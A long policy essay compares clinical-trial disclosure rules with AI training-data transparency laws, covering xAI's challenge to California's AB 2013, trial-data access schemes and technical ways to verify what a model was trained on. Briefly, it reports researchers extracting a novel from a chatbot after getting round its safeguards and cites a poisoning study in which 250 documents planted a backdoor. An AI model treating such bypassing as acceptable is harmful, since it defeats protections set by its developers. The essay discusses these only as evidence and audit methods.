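Trial results can help competitors even if they don't reveal how to make the drug. When a company learns that a rival's drug has failed, it has more reason to continue with its own because it faces one fewer competitor. But if the two drugs work in the same way, the failure also suggests that its own drug will fail.

In *Trials and Terminations* (2021), the economist Joshua Krieger tested which effect is stronger by comparing drug projects before and after news of a competitor's failure with projects that had received no such news. He found that learning had the larger effect. When the failed drug was for the same disease and used the same technology, companies became more than twice as likely to drop their own project.

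Whether this is good depends on how often the companies are right to quit. Suppose a final trial costs $100 million and success would be worth $300 million. With a 50% chance of success, the trial has an expected profit of $50 million. If a rival's failure lowers the chance to 20%, the company expects to lose $40 million and should stop. Stopping saves money and spares patients a treatment that probably does not work, but one in five drugs abandoned this way would have succeeded.

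Krieger studied news of failures in general, and companies announce many large failures to investors long before they post any results. His study therefore shows that rivals use this information, but not how much information the 2007 law added.

Cyrus Aghamolla and Richard Thakor (2022) found that private drug companies became more likely to go public if the trial disclosure law affected them more. A public company has to tell investors, and therefore rivals, about its projects. If the law had already forced a company to reveal some of this, it gave up less secrecy by going public. This suggests that the companies regarded trial information as valuable, though it does not show that they did less research.

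Disclosure could still discourage research in principle. A company might wait for a rival to test a risky idea first, or copy a successful approach with a slightly different molecule. Spending on drug research kept rising after the 2007 law, but nobody can observe how much companies would have spent without it.

AI developers would get less of the benefit Krieger found. Trial law covers failed drugs, whereas the EU and California require summaries only for models that reach users. Rivals therefore read only about the data mixtures that worked. A developer that wasted $50 million on a bad mixture can keep that secret, so others may repeat the mistake.

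### What is valuable in training data

xAI explained what it wants to protect in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). It gives the example of legal data. Most developers would think of using court websites, but a few might also use Justia, a free legal site, or the US Government Publishing Office. A rival that learned about a useful source could go and collect it. xAI also wants to protect the size of its datasets, its balance of text, images and audio, and its methods of cleaning data, because these show what the company thinks improves a model.

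The proportions of a training mix may be worth even more than the names of its sources. Suppose a developer trains 200 small models, at $50,000 each, to find out how many times to repeat its books and how much code to include. The answer costs $10 million but fits in a short table that a competitor could copy in an afternoon. The same is true of the recipe for synthetic data, which specifies which model writes the exercises, what instructions it gets, and how the developer discards the bad ones. Licence terms are valuable because a rival that knows what a newspaper charged can bargain for the same price or offer more for exclusive rights.

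The next table compares how far the two laws go into each of these.

| Information | Its use to a rival | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Shows what to collect | Large public datasets and top crawled domains | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Size | Shows how much data a result took | Three wide bands | Number of data points, in ranges |
| Mixture weights | Saves costly experiments | Not required | Not required |
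| Quality filters | Show what data to discard | Not required | Whether the developer cleaned the data, and why |
| Licences | Help in bargaining | Whether there are any, and for what kinds of data | Whether the developer bought or licensed data |
| Synthetic-data recipe | Can be copied directly | Names of generating models on the market | Whether the developer used synthetic data |

The European Commission therefore conceded most of what developers wanted. It doesn't ask for prices, weights or quality filters, and when it asks about methods, it usually accepts a narrative answer in general terms. It mainly requires developers to name their sources. Authors and photographers need that information most, so the concessions hurt them less than an auditor who wants to know how much each source contributed.

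California's law, AB 2013, contains no such compromise. It requires only a "high-level summary", but Hattingh (2026) points out in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that it has no exception for trade secrets. That left room for a lawsuit over how much detail the state can demand.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The next day it posted a short disclosure that, by its own account, gave away no trade secrets. It then asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026.

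The state had argued that xAI faced no real threat and so had no right to sue. According to PPC Land (2026), a news site that covers online advertising, the judge disagreed because xAI had complied only partly and the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it. He then considered xAI's claims that the law takes its property, compels it to speak, and is too vague.

### Does the law take property?

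The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be such property. Information counts as a trade secret if its owner has taken steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others do not know it. xAI cites confidentiality agreements, time-limited access and simulated security breaches as evidence that it has taken such steps.

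xAI makes the claim in two forms. In the stronger form, the law takes the property outright, because a trade secret consists of the right to keep others out and publication ends that right completely. Hattingh knows of nobody who has won a trade-secret case this way. He also notes that California would not acquire anything, since a published secret simply stops being one.

Under the weaker form of the claim, a court weighs the economic harm to xAI, the character of the government's action and the company's reasonable expectations when it invested. xAI began developing models in early 2023, before a legislator introduced AB 2013 in January 2024, and argues that it therefore had no warning. Hattingh replies that California already requires disclosures about products such as cookware and pesticides, and that nobody could have expected a new industry to stay unregulated.

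xAI's argument seems stronger for the models it released before the governor signed the law in September 2024 than for later ones. Grok-1 came out in November 2023 and Grok-2 in August 2024, but xAI released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, when it knew what the law would require. In *Monsanto*, the plaintiff had a good claim for data it had submitted under a promise of confidentiality, but none for data it submitted after the law allowed the government to disclose it.

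xAI had not shown that it had a secret to lose, so Judge Bernal did not go on to weigh expectations. He found that the company had described the industry in "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. It had acknowledged that many AI companies use some of the same datasets.

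Making a company describe a secret in order to protect it is less unfair than it may seem, because courts can take such evidence under seal. xAI itself cites orders protecting training data in other AI cases. The company could show a judge a source that none of its rivals uses and explain what it contributed to Grok.

xAI's own disclosure is a harder problem for the company. If the short document of 30 December satisfies the law, xAI has complied without losing anything. Its claim depends on California demanding more, which the state had not yet done.

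### Does the law compel speech?

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak as well as a right to speak, and companies have both rights. How much protection they get depends on which test a court applies, and much of the case is therefore about which test to use.

| Test | What California would have to show | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and a law tightly fitted to it | xAI |
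| Intermediate scrutiny | A substantial interest that the law directly advances without going further than necessary | Judge Bernal, on the early record |
| *Zauderer* review, named after a 1985 case on lawyers' advertisements | A factual, uncontroversial disclosure that serves a legitimate interest without an undue burden | Several of California's supporters |

xAI argues for strict scrutiny because the law dictates what it must say. It adds that the law favours some viewpoints, since it exempts models for security, aircraft and national defence, and that the state's real aim is to find and discourage data it considers biased. The company also argues that consumers judge a model by using it and learn nothing from a list of datasets.

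Judge Bernal agreed that a law forcing a company to address the public directly normally triggers strict scrutiny. But he thought these disclosures help people choose between AI products and so are probably commercial speech, which courts protect less. He relied on a 2025 decision in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies explain their prices. He also found that the phrase about biased data came from a labour group that supported the bill, not from the law or any legislator.

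According to PPC Land, the judge found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the information. He was less sure whether the law demanded more than it needed to. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he found "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but an injunction requires a likelihood of success.

xAI's point about consumers is stronger than this suggests. Few people choose a chatbot by reading about its datasets, and the readers with the clearest use for the information are authors, auditors and researchers, many of whom are not buying anything. The commercial-speech argument pushes California to defend the law mainly as advice to shoppers. Still, a hospital choosing a model has good reason to ask whether its developer trained it on patients' records, and the hospital is a customer.

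### Is the law too vague?

A law can be unconstitutional if ordinary people cannot tell what it requires. xAI complains that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point", and that a high-level summary might mean 100 words or 100 pages. The law also refers in one place to data used to train a system and in another to data used in its development, a category that could cover far more.

The judge noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty. A list of topics can also give fair warning without being exhaustive. He left some questions open, such as whether a developer must document another company's model inside its product, because xAI had not said it offered such a product.

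The vagueness and property claims are in tension. While the law is vague, a developer can write something general and keep its secrets. If California specified exactly what to disclose, the vagueness complaint would largely disappear, but xAI could then identify particular secrets that the state was demanding. The legislature would do better to list the required details, as the European Commission did, and state which ones a developer may withhold.

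### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the case is No. 26-1591. Its opening brief in May called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. In September it added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. California answers that the law requires only general facts about a product, and that xAI has still not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, summarises both sides' briefs.

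California has many supporters. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares the summary to an ingredient label. It mentions parents who want to know whether a developer used datasets known to contain child sexual abuse material, and financial advisers who must justify the tools they use for clients. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University usually defends free speech against the government, but Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports relaxed review for accurate facts about commercial products. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argues that removing dangerous material from training data is probably the best safeguard against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer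 has done this without disclosure of the data. A high-level summary might not show whether the material was removed.

Ingredient labels are a helpful but incomplete comparison for training data disclosure. A label lists ingredients in order of weight but omits the quantities and the method, roughly as an AI developer might name its data sources without revealing how much of each it used or how. However, food companies generally buy the same flour and sugar, whereas an AI developer may have found a data source that nobody else thought of.

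xAI's best argument is about where the state's power would stop. In a related case it filed *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to hear the drug industry's challenge to the Oregon pricing law. If a state can require any facts that buyers would like to know, xAI argues, it could ask Apple about its suppliers' labour practices or Rolex how it chooses its customers. At the Ninth Circuit hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the power to demand information ends.

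But xAI's alternative argument is also broad. In its brief, xAI argues that a company may keep quiet about what internal analysis shows about a product's efficacy and flaws, and trial results are findings of that kind. xAI concedes that health and safety warnings may be different, but a results table is not a warning, and a court that fully accepted this reasoning could also cast doubt on the duty to report trial results. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports similar fears about AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. A ruling for xAI on property or vagueness would threaten those laws less.

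The Ninth Circuit had not ruled by 28 November 2026, according to Popular AI. The district court has paused proceedings, and developers must still comply with the law. The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get a temporary injunction, so either side could still win the case afterward. If xAI loses the appeal, it can return to Judge Bernal with better evidence.

Two other cases could affect the outcome. In June the Supreme Court asked the federal government whether it should hear the challenge to the Oregon law (Moreno 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). If it overturned the lower court's decision, Judge Bernal's reasoning on commercial speech would lose its main support. In November the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report some greenhouse gas emissions but temporarily blocked its rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial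 risk (Law360, *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). That court could likewise block AB 2013's requirements for only some of its twelve topics.

The Oregon decision helps California less on the property claim. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that drug companies cannot expect to keep such secrets because they work in a highly regulated industry, but AI development was not highly regulated in 2023.

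### Patents and secrecy

This difference between the industries is part of a fourth limit on the comparison with trials. A drug company usually patents a new molecule before testing it on people, and a US patent lasts 20 years from the application. Suppose a company applies in 2018, finishes its main trial in 2026 and posts the results in 2027. Publication puts the company at some disadvantage because competitors can read every table and learn from the results, but they cannot sell the same molecule until 2038 without permission.

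An AI developer has no comparable protection for its data mixture, so it relies on secrecy. To patent a method, it would have to publish the method, and it could hardly tell whether a rival was using it, because training happens in private. If the developer names an overlooked public website as a source, a rival can crawl the site and train on it within a few months.

This is a good argument for protecting recipes but a weaker one for protecting sources. The largest developers appear to train on much the same public data, and a rival gains nothing from learning that a company used Common Crawl. Employees who change jobs also take some knowledge of sources with them. And a developer may hide a source because it fears a copyright suit more than a competitor. Such secrecy does not reward invention, so a law has much less reason to protect it.

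Drug companies also disclose the results of trials in which the drug failed. A patent on such a drug is nearly worthless, but knowing that it failed can save a rival $100 million. Congress decided that doctors and patients needed the results anyway. A legislature could reach the same conclusion about training data, but it should admit that a patent will not compensate developers for what they give up.

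### Three ways to protect a secret

Delayed disclosure is the remedy closest to clinical trial law. Suppose a list of sources would be worth $20 million to rivals when a model is released, and its value halves every six months as they find the sources themselves. The list would be worth $5 million after one year and $1.25 million after two, so a two-year delay would protect nearly all of its value.

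Delaying disclosure would also remove most of the benefit to the public. A trial certificate delays results mainly while doctors cannot prescribe the drug. A delay for AI would begin when the public starts using the model, and many models are obsolete within two years, so auditors would often learn what a model was trained on after its users had moved to another one. Delay makes more sense for internal models, which could be registered privately at training and documented publicly on release, as device trials are.

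Disclosure in ranges works well for quantities. A form could offer four bands for each source's share of training: under 5%, 5% to 20%, 20% to 50%, and over 50%. In the earlier example of a model trained on web text, code, books and synthetic text, readers would learn that most of the data came from the web and that books made up between 5% and 20%. A rival could not tell whether books were 6% or 19%, so it would still have to run its own experiments. The EU template could add such bands without revealing any developer's exact proportions. But ranges cannot keep a source's name secret, because a website is either on the list or not.

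Confidential filing protects everything from rivals, as long as the regulator keeps its files secure. Hattingh suggests that disclosure to regulators could serve some of the public interest, and the registries that Hadfield and McKernon proposed would work largely this way. Clinical trials give a reason for caution, because the FDA already held the worrying data on Vioxx and the antidepressants while doctors were prescribing them. An author also gains nothing from a filing she can't read, unless the regulator or someone else with access will answer her questions.

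These remedies suit different parts of the filing. Developers could publish the names of their datasets and the main domains they crawled when they release a model, give proportions as ranges, and file the exact proportions, filters and synthetic-data recipes in confidence. A developer with an unusual source could ask to redact it, which would address xAI's complaint that AB 2013 gives companies no way to mark information as confidential.

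The redaction rule would need limits, or developers could black out everything. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two laws on catastrophic AI risks, exempt trade secrets altogether, and Hattingh warns that this creates problems. An obvious one is that each company decides for itself what counts as a trade secret. A better rule would make the developer mark every redaction, give the regulator the missing text and explain how a competitor could use it. The regulator could then reject a claim that a data source is secret when much of the industry already uses it.

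## Giving auditors and researchers access, and checking that disclosures are true

When a developer files part of its training data disclosure in confidence, everyone else has to trust what they cannot read, and even a public summary is only the developer's own description. Medicine had the same problem with trial results. It now has two levels of access beyond the registry, and inspectors compare a sponsor's figures with hospital records. AI has the beginnings of similar arrangements, but no equivalent of hospital records to check a developer's disclosures against.

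### Study reports

A registry entry gives a trial's results in a few tables, while the clinical study report that the company writes for the regulator can be thousands of pages long. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has published these reports since October 2016 for medicines that companies apply to sell across the EU. According to EMA's *Clinical data publication*, each package also contains the protocol, a sample of the form for recording a patient's data, and the statistical methods. Readers need an account to view the reports on screen or download them. EMA's policy also covers applications that it rejected or that the company withdrew.

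Companies propose redactions and EMA reviews them. The agency holds that clinical data is generally not commercially confidential, so a company must justify each exception.

EMA stopped publishing clinical data at the end of 2018 because it was moving from London to Amsterdam, and the pandemic then prolonged the break for everything except COVID-19 medicines. It resumed in 2023, at first only for medicines with new active substances. Quigley (2024), in *Clinical data publication*, set out a plan to add other new medicines and new uses of existing ones, but not generics. EMA completed that expansion in 2025 and published 5,370 documents from 92 procedures that year, according to its *Key figures in 2025*. Lawmakers who promise access to AI training data should make it a statutory duty, because an understaffed agency can suspend its own policy, as EMA did for nearly five years.

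### Patients' data

A study report still contains the company's own analysis. To redo that analysis, a researcher needs the data on each patient. Two of the main sources are the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project, which mainly handles data from Johnson & Johnson's trials, and Vivli, a nonprofit platform on which 59 companies and research organisations list 8,711 studies.

*Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018) describes how YODA works. A researcher submits a proposal that names the team, the question and the trials. Reviewers at Yale judge its scientific merit without knowing who wrote it or who is funding it. The company checks whether it has the necessary data and can remove identifying details, but Yale makes the final decision on access.

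The researcher's institution then signs an agreement that normally lasts a year. It forbids trying to identify patients or using the data for lawsuits or commercial purposes. Researchers must report notable safety findings to the company and make their results public.

Companies have more control on Vivli. Vivli checks that the requesting team includes a statistician, the company or university that contributed the data checks whether it can meet the request, and an independent panel or scientific committee judges the proposal. Not every study goes through all three steps. The company that produced the data can refuse a request, according to *Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency's "Consultation on proposals for legislative changes for clinical trials"*, a response by trial methodologists to a British consultation. Under Pfizer's *Data requests* policy, an independent panel makes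 the final decision if Pfizer rejects a request on scientific grounds.

Approved researchers usually work on a remote computer. On Vivli, Pfizer lets them download their analyses but not the patients' data, and Pfizer cannot enter their workspace without permission. Vivli's standard workspace is free for a year and then costs $12 a day, while the most powerful costs $280 a day. Early users of YODA's platform found it hard to learn, sometimes lost work when programs closed, and had trouble combining data from trials from different sources.

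| | YODA (Johnson & Johnson), to August 2018 | Vivli, to 1 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 2,233 |
| Approved | 90 | 1,054 |
| Refused | 0 | 281 |
| Withdrawn or closed | 8 | 865 |
| Publications | 11 requests had led to at least one | 646 |

Researchers withdrew more than a third of their Vivli requests, about three times as many as Vivli or its contributors refused. The Vivli figures come from Vivli (2026), whose categories overlap somewhat. At YODA, researchers had abandoned 19 of the 82 projects that received data, because they lacked time or because nobody on the team could do the statistics on the secure platform. YODA later began reviewing each year whether researchers were still using their access. By January 2025 it had approved 431 proposals, which had led to 157 publications, according to Clinical Leader's *A Decade Of Data Sharing* (2025).

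Only 24 of the first 100 requests to YODA aimed to validate earlier findings. In *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* (2022), Siebert, Gaba and colleagues tried to validate the findings of 62 trials, chosen at random from the 292 main studies behind medicines approved in the EU from 2017 to 2019. They asked the sponsors for the data and obtained it for ten trials, after a median wait of 253 days. A researcher who had not seen the published results redid the main analyses and reached the original conclusions in all ten.

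This is reassuring about those ten trials, but sponsors may have been more willing to share data from sound trials than from doubtful ones. A re-analysis also starts from the sponsor's own dataset, so it will include any patients a doctor invented.

### Inspecting a trial

Someone has to visit the hospital to find out whether a patient was invented. According to FDA guidance, doctors who run trials of FDA-regulated products must let the agency's inspectors see and copy their records, including patients' case histories. Inspectors check the data the sponsor filed against the forms the doctor filled in and supporting records such as signed consents.

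The FDA inspects an average of two or three sites for each trial protocol it selects, according to *FDA's Good Clinical Practice Compliance Review for NDAs and BLAs* (Alfaro, 2024). A scoring tool ranks sites by the number of patients, the results they reported, complaints, serious adverse events, departures from the protocol, and the time since the last inspection. A site with unusually good results is therefore more likely to be inspected.

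In a Phase III trial that Alfaro describes, a doctor was supposed to rate each patient's condition on ten scales and enter the scores in an electronic device before a three-hour infusion of the drug. Infusion records showed that one patient's treatment ran from 9:30 to 12:30, but the device recorded the ratings as starting at 12:45. Another patient's infusion ended at 12:40, and the ratings began at 12:52. The doctor said they had examined the patients beforehand and entered the scores from memory. There were no paper notes to support this, and for some patients the doctor had used a colleague's login. The FDA recommended redoing the trial's analysis to see how much the doubtful data affected the results.

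The inspectors caught this because they could compare two independent records, one from the infusion and one from the device, neither of which would have looked suspicious by itself.

Serious findings are fairly rare. The FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* lists 609 completed inspections of doctors and other investigators. The agency found nothing objectionable in 484, problems that called for voluntary correction in 110, and problems serious enough for official action in 15. Since the FDA picks sites partly by risk, these figures don't show how common such problems are in trials generally. The prospect of a visit may also make investigators more careful.

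### What the AI Office can demand

The EU's AI Act has a confidential level of disclosure above the public summary. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request, although most free, open-source models are exempt. Annex XI of the act lists what the documentation must cover. On training data, it includes:

- the type and origin of the data, and how the provider cleaned and filtered it;
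- the number of data points, their scope and their main characteristics;
- how the provider obtained and selected the data;
- how it looked for unsuitable sources and identifiable biases.

This is much more than the public summary requires, especially on filtering and selection. The annex doesn't explicitly require the weight of each source in training, but the AI Office can request further information it needs to assess compliance.

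The office can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can fine a provider that refuses. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, reports that the office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those fail.

The act provides for access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and lets the Commission appoint independent experts to examine it. It does not mention access to the full set of training data. The AI Office could argue that it needs a sample of that data to check the documentation, but nobody seems to have tested that argument in court. Without the data, its experts can test how a model behaves much more easily than they can check what it was trained on.

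### Inspection by court order

Lawyers for authors and newspapers have come closest to inspecting a large developer's corpus. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case brought by authors, the two sides agreed on a protocol in September 2024 under which OpenAI would make training data available at its San Francisco office, on a secured computer without internet access. Visitors had to show identification, sign a confidentiality agreement and a log, and leave phones and cameras outside the room. They could take notes on a computer OpenAI provided and copy them to another device under supervision, but the notes could not include any training data.

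This resembles a Vivli workspace, except that the developer runs it and the people using it are the developer's opponents. In a parallel case, *The New York Times* and other publishers searched OpenAI's data on two virtual machines that the company had set up. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased search results from one of the machines. The company recovered much of the material, but without the original folder structure and file names, so the publishers could not rely on it to show where their articles had been used. OpenAI blamed a settings change that the publishers had requested. An independent host would have avoided the dispute, whichever side was right.

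Searching also takes skill. Shen and colleagues warn that a non-technical inspector may look only for exact strings of words and miss passages with typing errors, paraphrases and translations. A court inspection also mainly serves the parties to the lawsuit. Most authors cannot afford to sue, and confidentiality orders usually keep the findings from people outside the case unless they come out in a ruling or at trial.

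The proposed TRAIN Act would give copyright owners a cheaper way to find out whether a developer had trained on their work. An owner who believed in good faith that it had could ask a court clerk for a subpoena without first suing. The developer would have to hand over copies of the work or records that identified it. If it did not comply, courts would apply a rebuttable presumption that it had copied the work. California's AB 412, introduced in 2025, would require developers to answer such requests directly.

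Both bills would give authors something close to the membership query that current laws lack. But the developer would search its own corpus, and an author who was told "no" could not check the answer. The TRAIN Act's presumption would apply if the developer failed to respond, but not if it searched carelessly.

### Developers that publish everything

A few developers avoid these problems by publishing their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, does this for its OLMo models. In 2025 it released OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages in the training data that match parts of a model's answer word for word, usually within seconds. When training data is public, a novelist, for example, can search it for her own sentences without asking permission.

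Even when a developer publishes its training corpus, outsiders have to trust that it is the one the developer used, unless they have enough computing power to retrain the model and compare. Most large developers could not publish their corpora, because their licences for newspapers and books generally don't allow them to republish the text, and publishing users' conversations would violate those users' privacy.

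### Testing the model for traces of a document

If outsiders cannot see the corpus, they can look for traces of it in the model. Shen and colleagues distinguish between checking whether the developer used the data it disclosed and checking whether it disclosed all the data it used. The second is much harder, because a tester has to guess what is missing before testing for it.

Membership inference is the most direct way to test whether a model was trained on a particular document. A model usually assigns somewhat higher probabilities to text it was trained on than to similar text it wasn't, so the tester measures how well the model predicts the document. The difference is tiny for large models, because most documents appear only once or a few times in their trillions of training tokens.

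In 2025 Jamie Hayes and colleagues tested one of the strongest versions of this method on models with up to a billion parameters. This version requires training many comparison models, some with the document and some without. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random document from the training data above a random document from outside the training data, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. In realistic conditions the score stayed below 0.7. For many individual documents, the result depended so much on chance variations in training that it was no better than a coin toss.

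Suppose a test of roughly this quality flags 25% of the books a developer used and 10% of those it did not. A thousand novelists each test one book, and the developer used 100 of those books. The test correctly flags 25 books and wrongly flags 90, so the developer used about one in five of the flagged books. It misses the other 75 books the developer used.

The false alarm rate is hard to measure because the tester needs comparison documents that are known for certain to be outside the training data but are otherwise similar to it. Documents written after training ended are certain to be outside it, but they mention newer events and people. Some early tests looked impressive until other researchers showed that a program could match their results from the documents alone, without using the model.

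Long passages from a model's own output are better evidence. In January 2026, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported that they had extracted nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting round its safeguards, which chance cannot explain. Shorter passages need more care, because Shen and colleagues describe research in which models joined fragments to produce word-for-word text that did not appear as a passage in their training data. Extraction also misses a great deal of training data. Ahmed's team got only about 4% of the novel from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue, and this result shows little about whether OpenAI trained on the book. Most other books are probably harder to extract because they are quoted far less widely than Harry Potter.

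### Testing whole collections and planting markers

A weak signal becomes useful if there is enough of it. Suppose a model's scores for documents it trained on are higher by 0.1 standard deviations on average. For one document that is worthless. If a newspaper tests n articles it published and n similar articles that the developer cannot have seen, the difference between the averages, measured in standard errors, is

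0.1 × √(n/2).

With 1,000 articles in each group, this is 2.2. If the developer had used none of the articles, a value at least that high would occur by chance about once in 80 times. With 2,000 in each group, it is 3.2, which would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

Pratyush Maini and colleagues developed a test of this kind in 2024, and it raised no false alarms on the collections they tried. The test can mislead if the comparison texts differ in style or quality from the published ones. A newspaper might use unpublished drafts, but if drafts are generally clumsier than finished articles, the model will predict them less well whether or not it has seen the articles. In 2025 some of the same researchers used a model to write the comparison texts instead, and corrected for the remaining differences. The test is better suited to large collections, such as those of a newspaper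 or a big forum, than to a novelist's three books.

An author who plans ahead can do better by planting a marker. Suppose she generates 1,000 random strings of characters, picks one at random and hides it on her web pages. After the developer releases its model, she measures how well the model predicts each string. If the developer never trained on her pages, the planted string has exactly a one in 1,000 chance of being the best predicted, which is a firmer false alarm rate than any other outside test offers.

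But the marker has to appear in the training data often enough for the model to memorize it. Johnny Wei and colleagues found that they could reliably detect random strings in the training data of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, only if the strings occurred at least 90 times. Developers that remove duplicates and gibberish would delete many such markers, even without meaning to hide anything. STAMP, a subtler method published in 2025, involves rewriting a text in several ways and publishing one version at random. It detected sets of test questions that appeared only once in training and made up less than 0.001% of the tokens.

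Both methods must be in place before the developer collects the data, so they cannot help writers whose books already exist. They also require the probabilities a model assigns to given text, which many commercial services don't reveal. A regulator with access to the model could run the tests on writers' behalf.

### Committing to the data before training

Far stronger checks are possible if the developer cooperates, which the tests so far do not require. A cryptographic hash turns a document into a short fingerprint. A developer can fingerprint every document in its corpus, combine the fingerprints in pairs, and keep combining the results in pairs until a single 32-byte fingerprint remains. It can then file this final fingerprint with the regulator before training, as its commitment to the data.

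The developer can later prove that a particular document is in the corpus by revealing the document and the fingerprints that its own was combined with. In a corpus of a billion documents, this takes about 30 fingerprints, or roughly 1,000 bytes. If the developer sorts the fingerprints before combining them and an inspector has checked the order, the developer can also prove that an exact copy of a document is absent by showing the two adjacent fingerprints that its own would fall between.

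A commitment alone does not stop a developer from filing the fingerprint of one dataset and training on another. Preventing this requires the second part of the method, a proof that covers every training step from the randomly set starting parameters onwards. Cryptographers can produce such proofs without revealing the data, but so far only for small models. In 2024 one team took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. A large language model has thousands of times as many parameters, and training it takes many steps. Shen and colleagues also suggest training inside secure hardware that certifies which program is running and keeps the data sealed. This needs far less computing but requires trusting the chip's maker.

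Spot checks are more practical. The developer saves copies of the model at, say, 10,000 points during training. An inspector picks some of the intervals at random, reruns the training on the committed data, and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. If the developer used hidden data in 1% of the intervals, rerunning 100 random intervals would catch it 63% of the time, and rerunning 300 would catch it 95% of the time. Small discrepancies are harder to interpret, because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different chips, and the effect of a few hidden documents might look like that noise.

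| Check | What it needs | Main errors | Can it catch an omission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | The model's probabilities for the text | Often close to guessing | Poorly |
| Extracting long passages | Many queries, sometimes a way round safeguards | Misses most works | Yes, for works the model has memorised |
| Dataset-level test | Hundreds or thousands of documents and a matched comparison group | False alarms if the groups differ | Yes, for a collection the tester already suspects |
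| Planted marker | Planting before the developer collects data | Misses markers that are rare or filtered out | Yes, for marked works |
| Commitment alone | A filing before training | Covers exact copies only | No |
| Commitment with proof or spot checks | Saved copies of the model and much computing | May miss a few hidden documents | Yes, for any data outside the corpus |

Only the last of these can reveal data that nobody suspected. It would still miss a newspaper's archive if the archive reached the model only through synthetic exercises written by another model.

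### What a random sample can show

Once a developer has committed to a corpus, an auditor can draw documents from it at random, and the developer cannot remove the embarrassing ones first. Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 documents and finds no forbidden ones, such as instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. If a share p of the corpus were forbidden, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^3000. This is 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the share is below about 0.1%.

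In a corpus of a billion documents, 0.1% is a million. To lower the limit to 1,000 documents, the auditor would have to sample three million. At a minute each, reading them would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of one person's work, compared with 50 hours for a sample of 3,000. Ruling out 250 documents, the number that created a backdoor in the poisoning experiments of Souly et al., would take a sample of 12 million.

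The same 3,000 documents are enough to check a developer's account of its sources. If the developer correctly states that 5% of its documents are books, the share of books should fall between about 4.2% and 5.8% in 95% of such samples. The check would almost certainly catch a developer that reported only half its true share of books. Random sampling is therefore a good way to audit the composition of training data, though it is poor at finding rare material.

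When forbidden material is rare, software can screen every document and pass suspicious ones to human reviewers. Suppose 1,000 documents in a billion are forbidden, and the software catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless documents. Reviewers would receive 900 forbidden documents and about a million harmless ones. They would need a second, stricter filter or would have to concentrate on the likeliest sources. If 10 million documents came from scientific websites, and a random sample of 3,000 of these contained no forbidden documents, reviewers could estimate that at most about 10,000 of the 10 million were forbidden. The sample would not show how many forbidden documents came from other sources.

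### Nobody else has the records

A fifth limit on the comparison is that many people besides the sponsor hold records of a trial. The hospital has the patient's chart, the pharmacy has a record of the drug it dispensed, a laboratory has the blood results, and an ethics board has the approved protocol. Patients also know whether they took part. To invent a result without being caught, a sponsor would have to make it consistent with all of these sources or rely on nobody checking them.

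Only the developer holds its training corpus. If the developer deletes a folder of pirated books after training and shows an inspector the rest, the inspector may have no other record to check against.

Some evidence of what a developer trained on exists outside the company. Website owners keep logs of crawler visits, publishers know what they licensed, and contractors remember what they labelled. If a forum's logs show that a developer's crawler copied every page, the forum could challenge a summary that left it out. But the developer might have discarded the pages during filtering, and if it instead got them from Common Crawl, the logs would show only Common Crawl's visit. Former employees may know more than anyone, which is a good reason for a disclosure law to protect them if they report false filings.

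Verification can fail even for products that anyone can buy and have tested in a laboratory, such as food. Shen and colleagues recount that the FDA tested random samples in 1994 and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture nevertheless stopped checking labels by random sampling. Shen and colleagues doubt that agencies with few AI experts will do better with training data.

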